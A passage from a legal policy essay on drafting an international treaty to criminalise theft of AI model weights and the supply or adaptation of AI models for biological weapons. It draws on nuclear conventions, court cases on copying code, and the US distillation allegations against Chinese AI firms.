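| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.8 times | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Amodei | 4 times | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3 times | 6.8 × 10^23 |

The slowest and fastest estimates differ by a factor of about 25 after three years, so drafters would not know how steep to make an automatic yearly reduction and could not safely write one into the treaty. They could not rely on amending the treaty either, because the 2005 Amendment to the Physical Protection Convention took almost 11 years to enter into force. Any number would have to go in an annex or list that a smaller body could change quickly.

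In May 2026 the research institute Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by about four months. In that time, a threefold yearly improvement would lower the 10^26 figure only to about 6.9 × 10^25, but once a comparable open model is available, the group in State D does not need to train or steal a model at all. If a treaty copied the American exemption for closed models weaker than the best open one, it would protect most models for only a few months after release.

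This is a serious objection to the whole project. The jury convicted Ding 33 months after his last known upload. On the same timetable, a court would try the engineer more than two years after open models had overtaken the stolen weights. The treaty could still deter people from stealing the newest weights, but on average it would delay a determined group by only months.

The delay might be longer for the most dangerous models. A developer can remove dangerous biological information from the training data of a model it plans to publish, so an open model might match a closed one in general ability and still be less useful for making weapons. Governments could also restrict the publication of the most dangerous weights. If neither happens, a treaty against theft would do little to stop a group willing to wait for an equivalent open model.

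Whether the treaty covers stolen weights should depend on whether they met its definition on the day of the theft. Otherwise a defendant could benefit from a slow extradition, and a prosecutor bringing charges could not know whether the weights would still be covered at trial.

### Altered copies, parts and published models

A thief is unlikely to keep the file exactly as it was. The engineer might compress it by storing each parameter in four bits instead of eight, which would cut the file from 1 terabyte to 500 gigabytes. The group in State D might fine-tune it, which means giving it a little more training, to remove its safeguards. The four tests treat these cases differently:

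| What the accused has | Training compute | Measured capability | Official list | Owner's marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A full copy | Covered if records prove the total | Covered if tests prove the danger | Covered | Covered |
| A compressed copy | Covered, because the training total is the same | Needs new tests, as some ability may be lost | Covered if the list includes altered copies | Covered if the mark on the original is enough |
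| A fine-tuned derivative | Covered if earlier training counts | Needs new tests, and may be more dangerous | Covered if the list includes derivatives | Disputable, as others have added their own work |
| Part of the file | Unclear, as a part has no total of its own | Probably not covered if the part does not run | Covered if the list includes parts | Covered if the mark applies to every part |
| A model that its owner later publishes | Still above the line, so it needs an exemption | Still dangerous, so it needs an exemption | Covered until the body removes it | No longer secret |

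The treaty can settle most doubtful cases by protecting anything derived from the original file. The nuclear definition similarly includes any material that contains plutonium. To prove derivation, experts can compare the parameters in two files. Compression rounds the parameters and fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly, so a copy tends to remain recognisably close to its source. Models trained separately would not match this closely.

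This comparison is the closest thing to a repeatable laboratory test for weights. It shows where a file came from but not whether the model is dangerous, which is another reason to combine it with a list. The laboratory must let experts use its original weights without exposing them to a second theft. Heavy retraining could blur the match, and distillation, which trains a new model on the old one's outputs, copies no weights.

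It is harder to define which parts of a weight file the treaty should cover. Half a kilogram of plutonium is dangerous material in itself, and a thief who collects enough small amounts can make a bomb, whereas a tenth of a weight file may do nothing by itself. But ten people could each take a different tenth and put the model together later. The definition should therefore include parts that someone could combine into a working model, without making it a crime to copy a few harmless numbers.

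A treaty would need a carefully drawn exception for published weights. People who download weights after the owner publishes them have stolen nothing, but an engineer who took them before publication has still committed theft. Weights that a thief posts online should remain protected, because otherwise anyone could end the protection by leaking the file. However, millions of people might then have a copy, and prosecuting them all would be neither possible nor fair.

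A definition along these lines might read as follows. The wording is an illustration and comes from no published draft:

> "Protected weights" means the learned parameters of an AI model that, at the time of the act, was on the list kept under this Convention and that its owner had not published. The term includes altered or compressed copies, and any part that a person could combine with other parts to run the model.

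The clause would leave new models unprotected until the body listed them. The treaty could reduce that gap by requiring developers to register a model before its training passes a set amount of compute. Registration would automatically place the model on the list. Developers would then be responsible for measuring the compute, and a prosecutor would only have to produce the register to show that a model was listed. A small biological model would still need a separate decision, because it might never reach the threshold.

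## Defining the theft offence

Once drafters have decided which weights to protect, they need to decide which acts to punish. The offences listed in Article 7(1) of the amended Physical Protection Convention cover most of what the engineer did. But the list relies on the word "theft", and in some legal systems copying a file is not theft.

### The nuclear offences

Article 7(1), as it appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), requires each party to punish eleven kinds of intentional act. Five of them concern taking, holding or passing on nuclear material:

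- theft or robbery
- embezzlement or fraudulent obtaining
- carrying, sending or moving the material into or out of a state without lawful authority
- demanding the material by threat, force or other intimidation
- receiving, possessing, using or transferring it without lawful authority, if this causes or is likely to cause death, serious injury or substantial damage.

Two more offences cover attacks on nuclear facilities and threats, such as a threat to steal material unless a government gives in. The other four apply to people who attempt an offence, take part in one, organise or direct others, or contribute to a group that commits one. Contributing is an offence only if the person aims to further the group's criminal activity or knows that the group intends to commit an offence.

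Theft requires no intent to harm, but possession is an offence only if harm results or is likely. A dealer who knowingly buys stolen plutonium and stores it safely might therefore escape the possession charge, although a prosecutor could try others, such as smuggling if the dealer had moved the plutonium across a border. This gap matters little for plutonium, because it is dangerous to handle and few people can store it safely. It would matter much more for model weights, because a stored file injures nobody until someone uses it.

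### Why copying is not always theft

The convention does not define theft, so each state applies its own definition. In England, the Theft Act 1968 defines it as dishonestly appropriating property that belongs to another person, with the intention of permanently depriving them of it. Someone who only copies weights has no such intention, and it is doubtful whether the information in a weights file is property.

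The leading English case is *Oxford v Moss* (decided in 1978, reported in 1979). An engineering student had obtained a draft of his forthcoming exam paper. The prosecution accepted that he had not stolen the paper itself and accused him of stealing the confidential information in it. The court held that information is not property for the purposes of theft, and that the university's right to keep the contents confidential was a right over property rather than a right in property.

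The result isn't obvious from the statute. *Stop thief*, a note by the London law firm Macfarlanes, observes that the Act's definition of property includes "other intangible property", which sounds as though it should include information. The Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming English law, read the law as the court did. Its 1997 consultation paper, quoted by a contributor to Law Stack Exchange's *How does Theft Act 1968 s 4 exclude trade secrets*, said that trade secrets "cannot, in law, be stolen" and suggested a new offence.

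An American case is closer to the engineer's. Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer at Goldman Sachs, uploaded more than 500,000 lines of code from the bank's high-frequency trading system to a server in Germany, according to Midpage's *United States v. Aleynikov*. He then downloaded the code to his own devices. The trial judge dismissed a charge of illegal computer access, but Aleynikov was convicted on two other counts and sentenced to 97 months in prison. In 2012 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed both convictions.

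One of the charges in *United States v. Aleynikov* was under the National Stolen Property Act, which prohibits moving stolen "goods, wares, merchandise, securities or money" worth at least $5,000 across borders. The Second Circuit decided that code in digital form was none of these. As the Michigan Technology Law Review explains, Aleynikov never took physical control of anything when he downloaded the code.

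The other conviction was under the Economic Espionage Act, which then covered only trade secrets connected with a product "produced for" or "placed in" interstate or foreign commerce. FindLaw's *US v. Aleynikov* (2012) reports that the court found the trading system was neither, because Goldman used it itself and did not intend to sell it. A laboratory that sells access to a model but not its weights could have faced the same objection, especially if the model was unreleased.

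In December 2012, Congress amended the Economic Espionage Act to cover secrets related to a product or service "used in or intended for use in" commerce, even if the company does not plan to sell that product or service. Prosecutors used the amended Act to convict Linwei Ding of trade-secret theft. But the amendment did not change the meaning of "goods" in the National Stolen Property Act.

That can produce odd results. Samarth Agrawal also took a bank's trading code, but he carried it away on thousands of printed sheets. The Second Circuit upheld his convictions because the paper counted as goods, according to LexPlug's *United States v. Agrawal*. By the same reasoning, an engineer who carried a file out on the laboratory's own hard drive would have stolen goods, but one who uploaded the same file would not.

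A treaty that only required states to punish "theft of protected weights" would therefore leave some courts unsure whether the engineer had committed any offence. The drafters should describe the act of copying instead. New York already had a law like this, which banned making a tangible copy of secret scientific material. State prosecutors used it against Aleynikov after his federal convictions were overturned, and New York's highest court upheld the new conviction in 2018.

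### What each offence becomes for weights

The table adapts the nuclear offences to a file.

| Nuclear offence | Offence for weights | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or robbery | Copying weights without permission | The owner need not lose the file |
| Embezzlement or fraudulent obtaining | Misusing authorised access, or obtaining weights by deception | A valid login is no defence |
| Moving material across a border without authority | Sending weights abroad without permission | The sender must know that the file is going abroad |
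| Demanding material by threat | Demanding weights by threat, or threatening to publish stolen ones | The threat to publish is new |
| Possession or transfer that is likely to cause serious harm | Knowingly receiving, passing on or publishing stolen weights | Knowledge of the theft replaces likely harm |
| Attempt, participation, organising and contributing to a group | The same | Almost nothing |

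Staff at an AI company copy weights constantly, because the company runs its model on many machines. The offence should therefore cover only deliberately putting a copy outside the company's control. A server that the company rents would count as under its control, but one that an employee rents personally would not. An employee who breaks an internal rule by putting the weights on the wrong company machine would not commit the offence, and the company would handle the breach itself.

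Embezzlement describes the engineer's conduct better than theft does, because the laboratory had entrusted the engineer with access. A treaty that includes embezzlement would avoid the difficulty computer-crime law has with staff who hold valid logins. Fraudulent obtaining would cover an outsider who tricks the laboratory into sending the file, for example by posing as one of its approved hosting companies.

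An offence limited to weights would not cover some espionage against AI companies. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that US prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with trying to record confidential discussions of the company's technology using a hidden recorder. Such a recording might help a rival train a better model, but it would contain no weights. Trade-secret law is better suited to these cases, because a treaty covering every valuable secret about AI would be far broader than the nuclear treaties.

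**Transfer abroad.** Someone who sends weights abroad should be guilty of this offence only if they know that the weights are leaving the country. A plutonium smuggler knows when they are crossing a border, but someone who uploads a file may not know where the hosting company stores it. The offence would add little to the case against an engineer who uploads weights without permission, because that is already unauthorised copying. It would be more useful against a courier who carries a hard drive abroad for someone else, or a company that is allowed to hold weights in one country but not to export them.

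**Extortion.** The nuclear list's offence of demanding material under threat is easy to adapt to weights, but someone who already has a copy can threaten to publish it unless the laboratory pays. Article 7(1) has no exact equivalent of this second threat. It covers threats to use nuclear material to cause serious harm, while a threat to publish weights may not specify any harm beyond the loss of secrecy. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports that Google's threat researchers consider model weights a valuable target for extortion as well as espionage, so drafters should include the threat to publish.

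The rule on attempts is useful because the files are large. If the laboratory cut the engineer's connection after an hour, the server in State C would have about 450 gigabytes, or 45% of the file. Experts might disagree about whether that part was usable, but the engineer would clearly have attempted to copy the whole file. The rule on helping a group would cover a broker who knows the weights are stolen and introduces the engineer to buyers, but not a hosting company that rents out a server without knowing what the customer stores there.

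### Receiving and publishing stolen weights

The possession offence changes most because weights do no harm in storage. If a treaty copied the nuclear wording, a prosecutor would have to show that the buyer's possession of the file was likely to kill or seriously injure someone. That likelihood depends on the buyer's skill, equipment and plans, and experts could dispute it at length. A rule against knowingly receiving stolen weights would let the prosecutor focus on whether the buyer knew they were stolen.

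A company might also buy a model from a dealer in good faith and learn a month later that it was stolen. It would be unfair to treat the purchase as a crime, but reasonable to punish the company if it sold copies after learning of the theft. The treaty could give such a holder a short period to report the file to the authorities and delete it.

Publishing the weights may be the most harmful act, since one upload can give copies to people in every country. The person who posts the file may not be the person who took it, and may not ask for money. A publication offence should therefore not require a profit motive. That requirement is one of the weaknesses of trade-secret law.

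The treaty could punish people who publish leaked weights or pass them on, but exempt those who only download them once they are public. That exemption would also protect a terrorist group that waited for a leak, so the treaty would need a separate offence based on what the group intended to do with the model. The exemption should not cover private sales like the engineer's, where there are few buyers and each has good reason to ask where the weights came from.

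### Exceptions for researchers, whistleblowers and journalists

The nuclear list has no exceptions for these groups. It prohibits possession and smuggling "without lawful authority", which leaves national law to decide who may hold the material. Few people have a good reason to take plutonium without permission, but some have good reasons to break an AI laboratory's rules about its files.

Security researchers hired by a laboratory to test its defences have its permission, so they need no exception. But an independent researcher who finds a laboratory's weights on an open server may need to download a small part of the file to prove they are exposed. A narrow exception could protect someone who takes only what is necessary to demonstrate the flaw, reports it promptly and then deletes the copy.

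A whistleblower usually needs to reveal documents or test results, which would fall outside the offence because they are not weights. In rare cases, the weights themselves might be the evidence, such as when a company has concealed a model's dangerous ability from its regulator. The treaty could allow an employee to give a copy of the weights to an official body the state has chosen in advance. It should not allow the employee to post them online, because someone who believes all AI models should be free could then call any leak whistleblowing.

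Journalists need to report a theft, and may want an expert to confirm that a sample is genuine. They do not need to publish the file, since readers learn nothing from a trillion numbers. An exception for holding a sample would therefore protect reporting without permitting publication. A newspaper could still argue, as some would, that developers should release their weights because the public has an interest in using powerful models, but it would not need to publish the weights itself to do so.

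### Distillation

A company can also acquire some of a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on the first model's answers. Distillation could count as theft if the treaty defined theft as taking a model's abilities, but it would not if the treaty defined theft as copying weights.

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cyber-defence agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. The agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also allege that the companies used middlemen called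 transfer stations to get around regional restrictions, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

The agencies acknowledge that distillation is a "legitimate and useful technique" in AI research, but they object to the campaigns' scale, concealment and breaches of the American companies' terms of use. The advisory's accusations have not been tested in court. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, which is hard to accept as written because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out.

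China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day as groundless and said that the United States was using distillation "as a pretext to achieve industrial monopoly", according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. The ministry also described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, Chen and Li (2026) report in the state-run Global Times (*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

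Shepard (2026) reported for Bloomberg, in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*, that none of the six companies immediately answered requests for comment. Moonshot declined to comment when AFP asked. Hindustan Times' *Is China Stealing American AI?* reported that in July a Moonshot executive had attributed the performance of the company's Kimi K3 model to fundamental innovations rather than distillation or copying.

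Those who call distillation theft point out that the companies doing it deceive their rivals and avoid much of the cost of research. CNN reports Anthropic's claim that three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) argues that distillation is also a safety risk because a distilled model may keep the original's abilities but lose its safeguards. Someone making a weapon could then get a dangerous model without anyone stealing weights.

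Some legal specialists, however, told the Wall Street Journal (in an article republished by the Hindustan Times) that distillation alone probably isn't theft. They doubt that a model's answers are intellectual property and compare a developer who distills a model to an aspiring writer who learns from books. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, is among the US researchers who say that distillation is not the main reason for China's recent progress. The charge of double standards also has some basis, because Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had trained on OpenAI's outputs (Moon, 2026, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*).

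American lawmakers have found it difficult to separate wrongful distillation from ordinary research. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would create sanctions, not a new crime. As introduced, the bill defines a "model extraction attack" as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation in order to develop or improve another model. The querying must also meet one of these conditions:

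- it gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
- it uses fraudulent or unauthorised credentials
- it breaks terms of use that specifically prohibit training another model on the outputs.

Officials could infer the purpose from evidence such as the number of queries, the use of coordinated accounts, or query timing that matched another model's development. The definition's third condition is enough by itself, so a foreign student who opened an account honestly and trained a small model on the answers could meet the definition.

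Maldonado objects to relying on terms of service, because they are private contracts that differ between companies and change often. She would require both intentional account fraud and systematic extraction, and would protect academic research, open-source development and security testing. Her objection is even stronger for a treaty that made breaking those terms a crime, because a company could then change the criminal law of every state party by editing its terms.

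Her narrower test is better, but it would still need a definition of systematic extraction. Anthropic's figures average roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could also reach, so investigators would have to prove that the accounts were working together. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports on an October 2026 bill that would direct the US standards agency to work with industry on a definition of distillation attacks. A treaty should not criminalize an act before the United States, the country most concerned about it, has agreed on how to define it.

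Distillation should therefore stay outside the theft offence. States can still punish people who open accounts fraudulently, and companies can sue for breach of contract. The treaty would need to make clear that "fraudulent obtaining" applies to a model's weights and not to its answers, or prosecutors might use it against distillers. Reconstructing a model's actual parameters by querying it would be a form of copying, so the offence should cover it.

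### An illustrative clause

The following wording is again only an illustration. The nuclear treaty's rules on attempt, participation, organising and contributing could follow it almost unchanged.

> 1. A person commits an offence if the person intentionally, and without the owner's permission or other lawful authority:
>
> (a) copies protected weights to a place outside the owner's control, or knowingly sends them to another State;
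>
> (b) obtains protected weights by deception;
>
> (c) demands protected weights by threat, or threatens to publish them; or
>
> (d) receives, passes on or publishes protected weights, knowing that someone took them without permission.
>
> 2. Paragraph 1 does not apply to a person who discloses weights to an authority that a State Party has designated, who holds only what they need to report a security flaw or a theft, or who only downloads weights that are already public.
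>
> 3. Training a model on the outputs of another model is not an offence under this Article.

The engineer commits an offence under paragraph 1(a) by copying the weights to the server in State C, even though the login was valid, the laboratory still has its file and the engineer had not yet found a buyer. Selling the copy to the group is a further offence under paragraph 1(d), whether or not the engineer knows about the biological weapon.

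The buyer in State D is guilty under paragraph 1(d) if the prosecutor can prove that the buyer knew the weights were stolen. A secret sale by one employee would be strong evidence of that knowledge if the laboratory had never let anyone download the model. A buyer who honestly believed that the engineer had a licence to sell the model would not be guilty of receiving stolen weights, even if the buyer planned to use them to make a weapon.

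## Defining an offence of building weapons with AI

A group that wants to make a biological weapon may get its AI model honestly, by buying it in good faith or downloading open weights. Prosecutors then need an offence based on what the group intends to do. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention contains such an offence for radioactive material, which lets police act before anyone is hurt. But other treaties already ban biological weapons however they are made, so drafters must work out what a new offence would add.

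### How the nuclear convention punishes preparation

Under Article 2 of the convention, in the text that the Centre for International Law published, a person commits an offence by unlawfully and intentionally:

- possessing radioactive material, or making or possessing a device, with intent to kill, seriously injure, or cause substantial damage to property or the environment
- using radioactive material or a device, or using or damaging a nuclear facility so that it releases or may release radioactive material, either with one of those intentions or to force someone to do something.

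The article also makes it an offence to credibly threaten such use, or to demand material, a device or a facility by force or credible threat. It covers people who attempt to possess or use the material, accomplices, organisers and, on the same terms as the amended Physical Protection Convention, people who contribute to a group's crime.

Suppose a man buys a strong radioactive source, keeps it in a rented garage and plans to scatter it in a railway station. He has committed the full offence once he has the source, even if it never leaves the garage. If the seller was an undercover officer who delivered nothing, the buyer has still attempted the offence. A friend who rented the garage for him, knowing the plan, is an accomplice.

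A company that inspects welds may lawfully own an identical source, so the man's guilt depends on his intention. But the source helps prove that intention, because few private individuals have any reason to keep one in a garage.

Drafters cannot adapt the offence of possessing radioactive material with intent to kill by simply replacing "radioactive material" with "an AI model". Millions of people have AI models on their computers, and someone who downloaded a popular open model and wrote violent fantasies in a diary might be guilty of the new offence. Having the model would prove nothing, so the court would be convicting that person almost entirely for their thoughts. An offence involving AI needs a further act that points towards building a weapon, such as obtaining a pathogen or adapting the model to help make the weapon.

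### Whether it matters that the weapon-maker used AI

If two people grow the same pathogen in order to kill, and one learned how from textbooks and the other from an AI model, they are equally dangerous and equally guilty. It would be strange to charge only the second with an international crime. The nuclear convention singles out radioactive material because the material does the harm, whereas an AI model's role is more like that of an instructor or a skilled assistant.

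The case for treating AI differently is stronger when the accused is a supplier. A human expert can help only a few groups and has to deal with them personally. Someone who adapts a model for weapons work can sell the same file to hundreds of buyers and never learn what they do with it. The buyers will still have the file after the seller is arrested.

### What existing treaties cover

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons. Article IV requires each party to prohibit and prevent these activities on its territory and anywhere else under its control, but lets the party choose the legal means. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is stricter because it requires criminal penalties, which must also apply to a party's own nationals abroad.

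Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every UN member to have laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Those laws must also cover attempts, assistance and financing, so states should already prohibit knowingly supplying a model to a group that is making a biological weapon.

The Terrorist Bombings Convention of 1997 covers attacks on public places, government facilities, transport and infrastructure. It defines lethal devices to include those that release biological agents or toxins.

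| Instrument | Making or possessing a biological weapon | Using one | Duty to extradite or prosecute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes | Not named in the ban | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Only toxins, which both conventions cover | Only toxins | No |
| Resolution 1540 | Yes, by non-state actors | Yes, by non-state actors | No |
| Terrorist Bombings Convention | No, unless it amounts to an attempted attack | Yes, against the places listed | Yes |

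States have agreed to ban making biological weapons but have not accepted a general duty to extradite or prosecute the people who make them (the gap in the top right of the table). Meselson and Robinson (2004), in *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons*, pointed out that neither the Biological nor the Chemical Weapons Convention deals with extradition. The conventions also do not require a state to establish jurisdiction over a foreigner on its territory who committed the offence elsewhere.

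Suppose a member of the group, a national of State D, makes a pathogen there and flees to State C before anyone releases it. The Biological Weapons Convention requires State C to prohibit biological weapons on its own territory, but it does not require State C to be able to try a foreigner for making one in State D. If State D does not request extradition, perhaps because its government is weak or sympathetic to the group, State C may have to let the suspect go. A nuclear terrorist in the same position would face extradition or a referral to State C's prosecutors.

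Other instruments fill only part of this gap. A 2005 protocol on maritime safety and the 2010 Beijing Convention on civil aviation require parties to extradite or prosecute people who, in certain circumstances, knowingly transport biological weapons by ship or aircraft. Security Council Resolution 1373, adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, requires states to deny terrorists safe haven and bring them to justice. But it does not define terrorism or set out an extradition procedure, and some countries might not treat a scientist who makes a weapon purely for money as a terrorist.

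### Two attempts to fill the gap

Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and Robinson, a weapons specialist at the University of Sussex, ran a joint research programme that began drafting a treaty in 1996. The text appeared in their journal, *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (1998). The Harvard Sussex draft would make it an offence to knowingly develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use a biological or chemical weapon. It would also be an offence to prepare to use one, keep a facility intended for making them, or assist any of these activities. A state that found a suspect on its territory would have to extradite or prosecute them, whatever their nationality and wherever the offence took place.

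Unlike the nuclear convention, the draft does not require intent to kill. It borrows the Biological Weapons Convention's definition, which covers agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A scientist who knowingly makes such an agent for sale would be guilty even if they did not care whether the buyer used it. Anyone who reasonably believed that the treaty did not prohibit their actions would have a defence.

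The proposal had some government support. The Netherlands presented it to a European Union working group in January 2002. According to Meselson and Robinson, the British Foreign Office told Parliament in November 2002 that the government would be ready to see it taken forward. Meselson and Robinson thought negotiators could finish the text in a year if the UN General Assembly sent it to its legal committee, but no treaty followed.

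Russia proposed another treaty, on chemical terrorism, in March 2016, after chemical attacks in Syria and Iraq. Its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, wanted a separate convention because he thought the Chemical Weapons Convention did not fully address the problem, as Mitra-Jha reported in *Russia proposes new convention, calls it realistic and reliable* (2016). Russia took the idea to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva that works by consensus. When several delegations asked to include biological terrorism, Russia saw no great obstacle, according to UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Hears Statements by Russia, Sri Lanka, United States, Italy* (2016).

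The first draft was narrower than the Harvard Sussex one in an important respect. Its Article 2, as Morning Star's *How a toxin weapons control initiative at the UN bombed* quotes it, made it a crime to use a chemical weapon with intent to kill or seriously injure, but only if the attack also had a specified purpose. A prosecutor would have had to prove both.

Western governments opposed the plan. In May, according to UN Geneva, the United States told the Conference that any gap lay in how states implemented existing law. Norway agreed, and Germany preferred to rely on existing measures. In August the United States argued that there were "no serious gaps in the existing international framework", citing the two weapons conventions, the Terrorist Bombings Convention and Resolution 1540. It added that Russia's treaty would itself depend on national laws and that negotiating it could distract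 governments. According to UN Geneva, the United Kingdom did not see how a new convention would make attacks less likely or offenders easier to hold to account.

Other states were more receptive. China thought the risk of chemical and biological attacks was rising sharply and that the subject deserved the Conference's "utmost consideration". Switzerland supported consolidating the existing rules and suggested rewording the text if states could not agree. Russia replied to its critics that Resolution 1540 dealt mainly with non-proliferation and that existing law had failed to resolve some specific situations. A year after making the proposal, Russia was still asking the Conference to begin preparatory work, according to TASS's *Russia suggests Conference on Disarmament discuss problem of bio and chemical terrorism* (2017). This proposal did not lead to a treaty either.

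The United States overstated its case when it claimed there were no serious gaps, because none of the instruments it cited creates a general duty to extradite or prosecute someone for making a biological weapon. But its point about implementation was sound, because a state that has not passed laws under Resolution 1540 may not pass them under a new treaty either.

Some of the opposition was about the Conference rather than the proposed crime. The Conference had been deadlocked for about 20 years, and Russia openly hoped that the proposal would get it working again. Russia also linked its plan to a British proposal on nuclear disarmament, and the United Kingdom objected to having to accept both as a package. Anyone proposing an AI weapons offence can still expect the same objection about existing law, and the most convincing answer is that existing law has no duty to extradite or prosecute.

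### Three ways to write the offence

The simplest design is a weapons offence that does not mention AI. It would punish making, acquiring or possessing a biological weapon, and states would have to extradite or prosecute suspects. Prosecutors would not have to show which model the group used or how much it helped, and the offence would not go out of date as technology changed. Drafters could also keep the treaty short by applying the duty to extradite or prosecute to crimes that Resolution 1540 already requires states to have in their laws.

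Another option is to treat the use of AI as an aggravating factor, for which a court may give a longer sentence. Italy did this in 2025 for crimes in general, where AI served as an insidious means, hindered people's defences or made the consequences worse. Such a rule would add little to a treaty on biological weapons. The maximum penalty for making them is already life imprisonment in the United Kingdom and the United States, and suppression conventions usually leave the length of sentences to each state. Courts would also have to hear experts argue over whether the model made a difference.

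A separate offence of supplying or adapting a model for weapons work would cover conduct that the nuclear convention's rule on contributing to a group's crime may miss. That rule punishes people who contribute to "the commission" of an offence by a group. If an engineer sells model weights to a group that has a plan but has not yet tried to obtain a pathogen, there may be no offence for the engineer to contribute to, whereas a supply offence would be complete when the sale was made.

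| Who is accused | Weapons offence | AI as an aggravating factor | Supply or adaptation offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group that made a weapon with AI | Guilty | Guilty, with a longer sentence | Guilty if it adapted the model for the purpose |
| A group that made the same weapon from textbooks | Guilty | Guilty, with the usual sentence | Not guilty |
| A group with a model and a plan, but no pathogen | Guilty only if the law covers preparation | The same, with a longer sentence if convicted | Guilty if it adapted the model for the purpose |
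| The engineer, who knows the plan and sells before the group starts | Possibly not guilty | Possibly not guilty | Guilty |
| The engineer, who knows nothing of the plan | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty, but still guilty of the theft |

The weapons offence and the supply offence work best together. The weapons offence covers the people who make the weapon, with or without AI, and the supply offence covers those who help them at an earlier stage. A treaty limited to AI could include only the supply offence, but then a person who supplied the model would face extradition or prosecution while the person who used it to make the weapon might not.

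### The British offence of possessing an AI tool

The United Kingdom has already legislated to make possessing certain AI models a crime. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* prohibits making or adapting a tool for generating child sexual abuse images, and possessing, supplying or offering to supply one. The definition of a tool includes programs, electronic information and services, so it covers a file of weights. The maximum sentence is five years.

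The offence may not be in force yet. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, and some of its provisions took effect on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). But in late August the official text still marked section 72 as not yet in force, and it is unclear whether ministers have since set a start date.

Offenders were training ordinary image models on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and selling the resulting models. The Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. The law already banned the images but not the models. The new offence allows police to charge someone for having such a model without proving that the person generated an image with it or meant to.

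Whether the law covers a tool depends on what someone made or adapted it to do. An ordinary image model does not become illegal merely because an offender could misuse it, and the Home Office says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". A treaty could likewise punish people who adapt a model to help make weapons, but not the model's original developer.

Other parts of the offence are harder to copy. The images are illegal whoever makes them, so a tool adapted to produce them has almost no legitimate private use. Vaccine researchers, however, need much of the same knowledge about pathogens as weapon-makers. Police can also recognise an abuse image, but only specialists could judge whether a model had given useful help with a weapon. Finally, Parliament was responding to a known trade, whereas no comparable trade in models adapted for biological weapons appears to be publicly documented.

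A treaty should therefore require proof of a weapons purpose rather than ban possession alone. Under the British law, someone charged with possessing or supplying a tool can escape conviction by proving that they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what it was. That is a heavy burden for a biologist who downloads a model from a colleague, so for a weapons offence the prosecutor should have to prove what the biologist knew.

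### Research, and where a developer's liability should stop

Scientists grow dangerous pathogens to develop vaccines, and safety researchers try to get dangerous answers out of AI models to find out how much help the models give. Both activities may look suspicious to outsiders. The Biological Weapons Convention's definition protects the vaccine scientists, because their work has a peaceful purpose and they keep only the quantities of pathogens which that purpose justifies.

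Safety researchers need similar protection. A tester may adapt a model by fine-tuning it to see how dangerous it could become in the wrong hands. British ministers will be able to authorise chosen organisations to possess image generators for testing. Authorisation gives testers legal certainty but can exclude independent researchers whom the government does not know or like. A treaty could let states authorise testers while requiring prosecutors to prove that anyone else adapted the model for use in a weapon.

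An AI developer that serves millions of people knows that some of them will probably try to misuse its model. Some developers also publish tests showing that their models could help people build weapons. If such general knowledge made a developer guilty, its own safety report would be evidence against it, and it would have a reason to stop testing.

The offence should require the supplier to know that a particular customer intends to make a weapon, but not necessarily to know the customer's name. A developer would then be guilty if it learned of such a plan and kept serving the customer, but not if it closed the account and reported it, as Anthropic did when it found work that could support biological weapons. The British offence similarly exempts companies that store users' files if they did not know that a file was an illegal image generator and removed it promptly once they did.

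This test is too narrow to cover someone who adapts a model for weapons work and sells it to anonymous buyers. The seller may know nothing about any buyer's plans, but has already shown a criminal purpose by adapting the model. The offence should cover the seller without requiring proof about the buyers.

Publishing open weights is the hardest case, because a developer who learns of misuse cannot cut off someone who has already downloaded the model. The supply offence should not apply to a developer who published a model for ordinary purposes, even if the decision was careless, because that would treat taking a bad risk as complicity in mass murder. Governments can deal with carelessness through safety rules, fines and civil claims.

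An illustrative clause, which comes from no published draft, might read:

> 1. A person commits an offence if the person unlawfully and knowingly:
>
> (a) makes, acquires or possesses a biological or chemical weapon, as the Conventions of 1972 and 1993 define it;
>
> (b) adapts an AI model for the purpose of helping anyone to make such a weapon; or
>
> (c) supplies an AI model, or access to one, knowing that the recipient intends to use it to make such a weapon.
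>
> 2. Paragraph 1(b) and (c) apply whether or not anyone makes the weapon.
>
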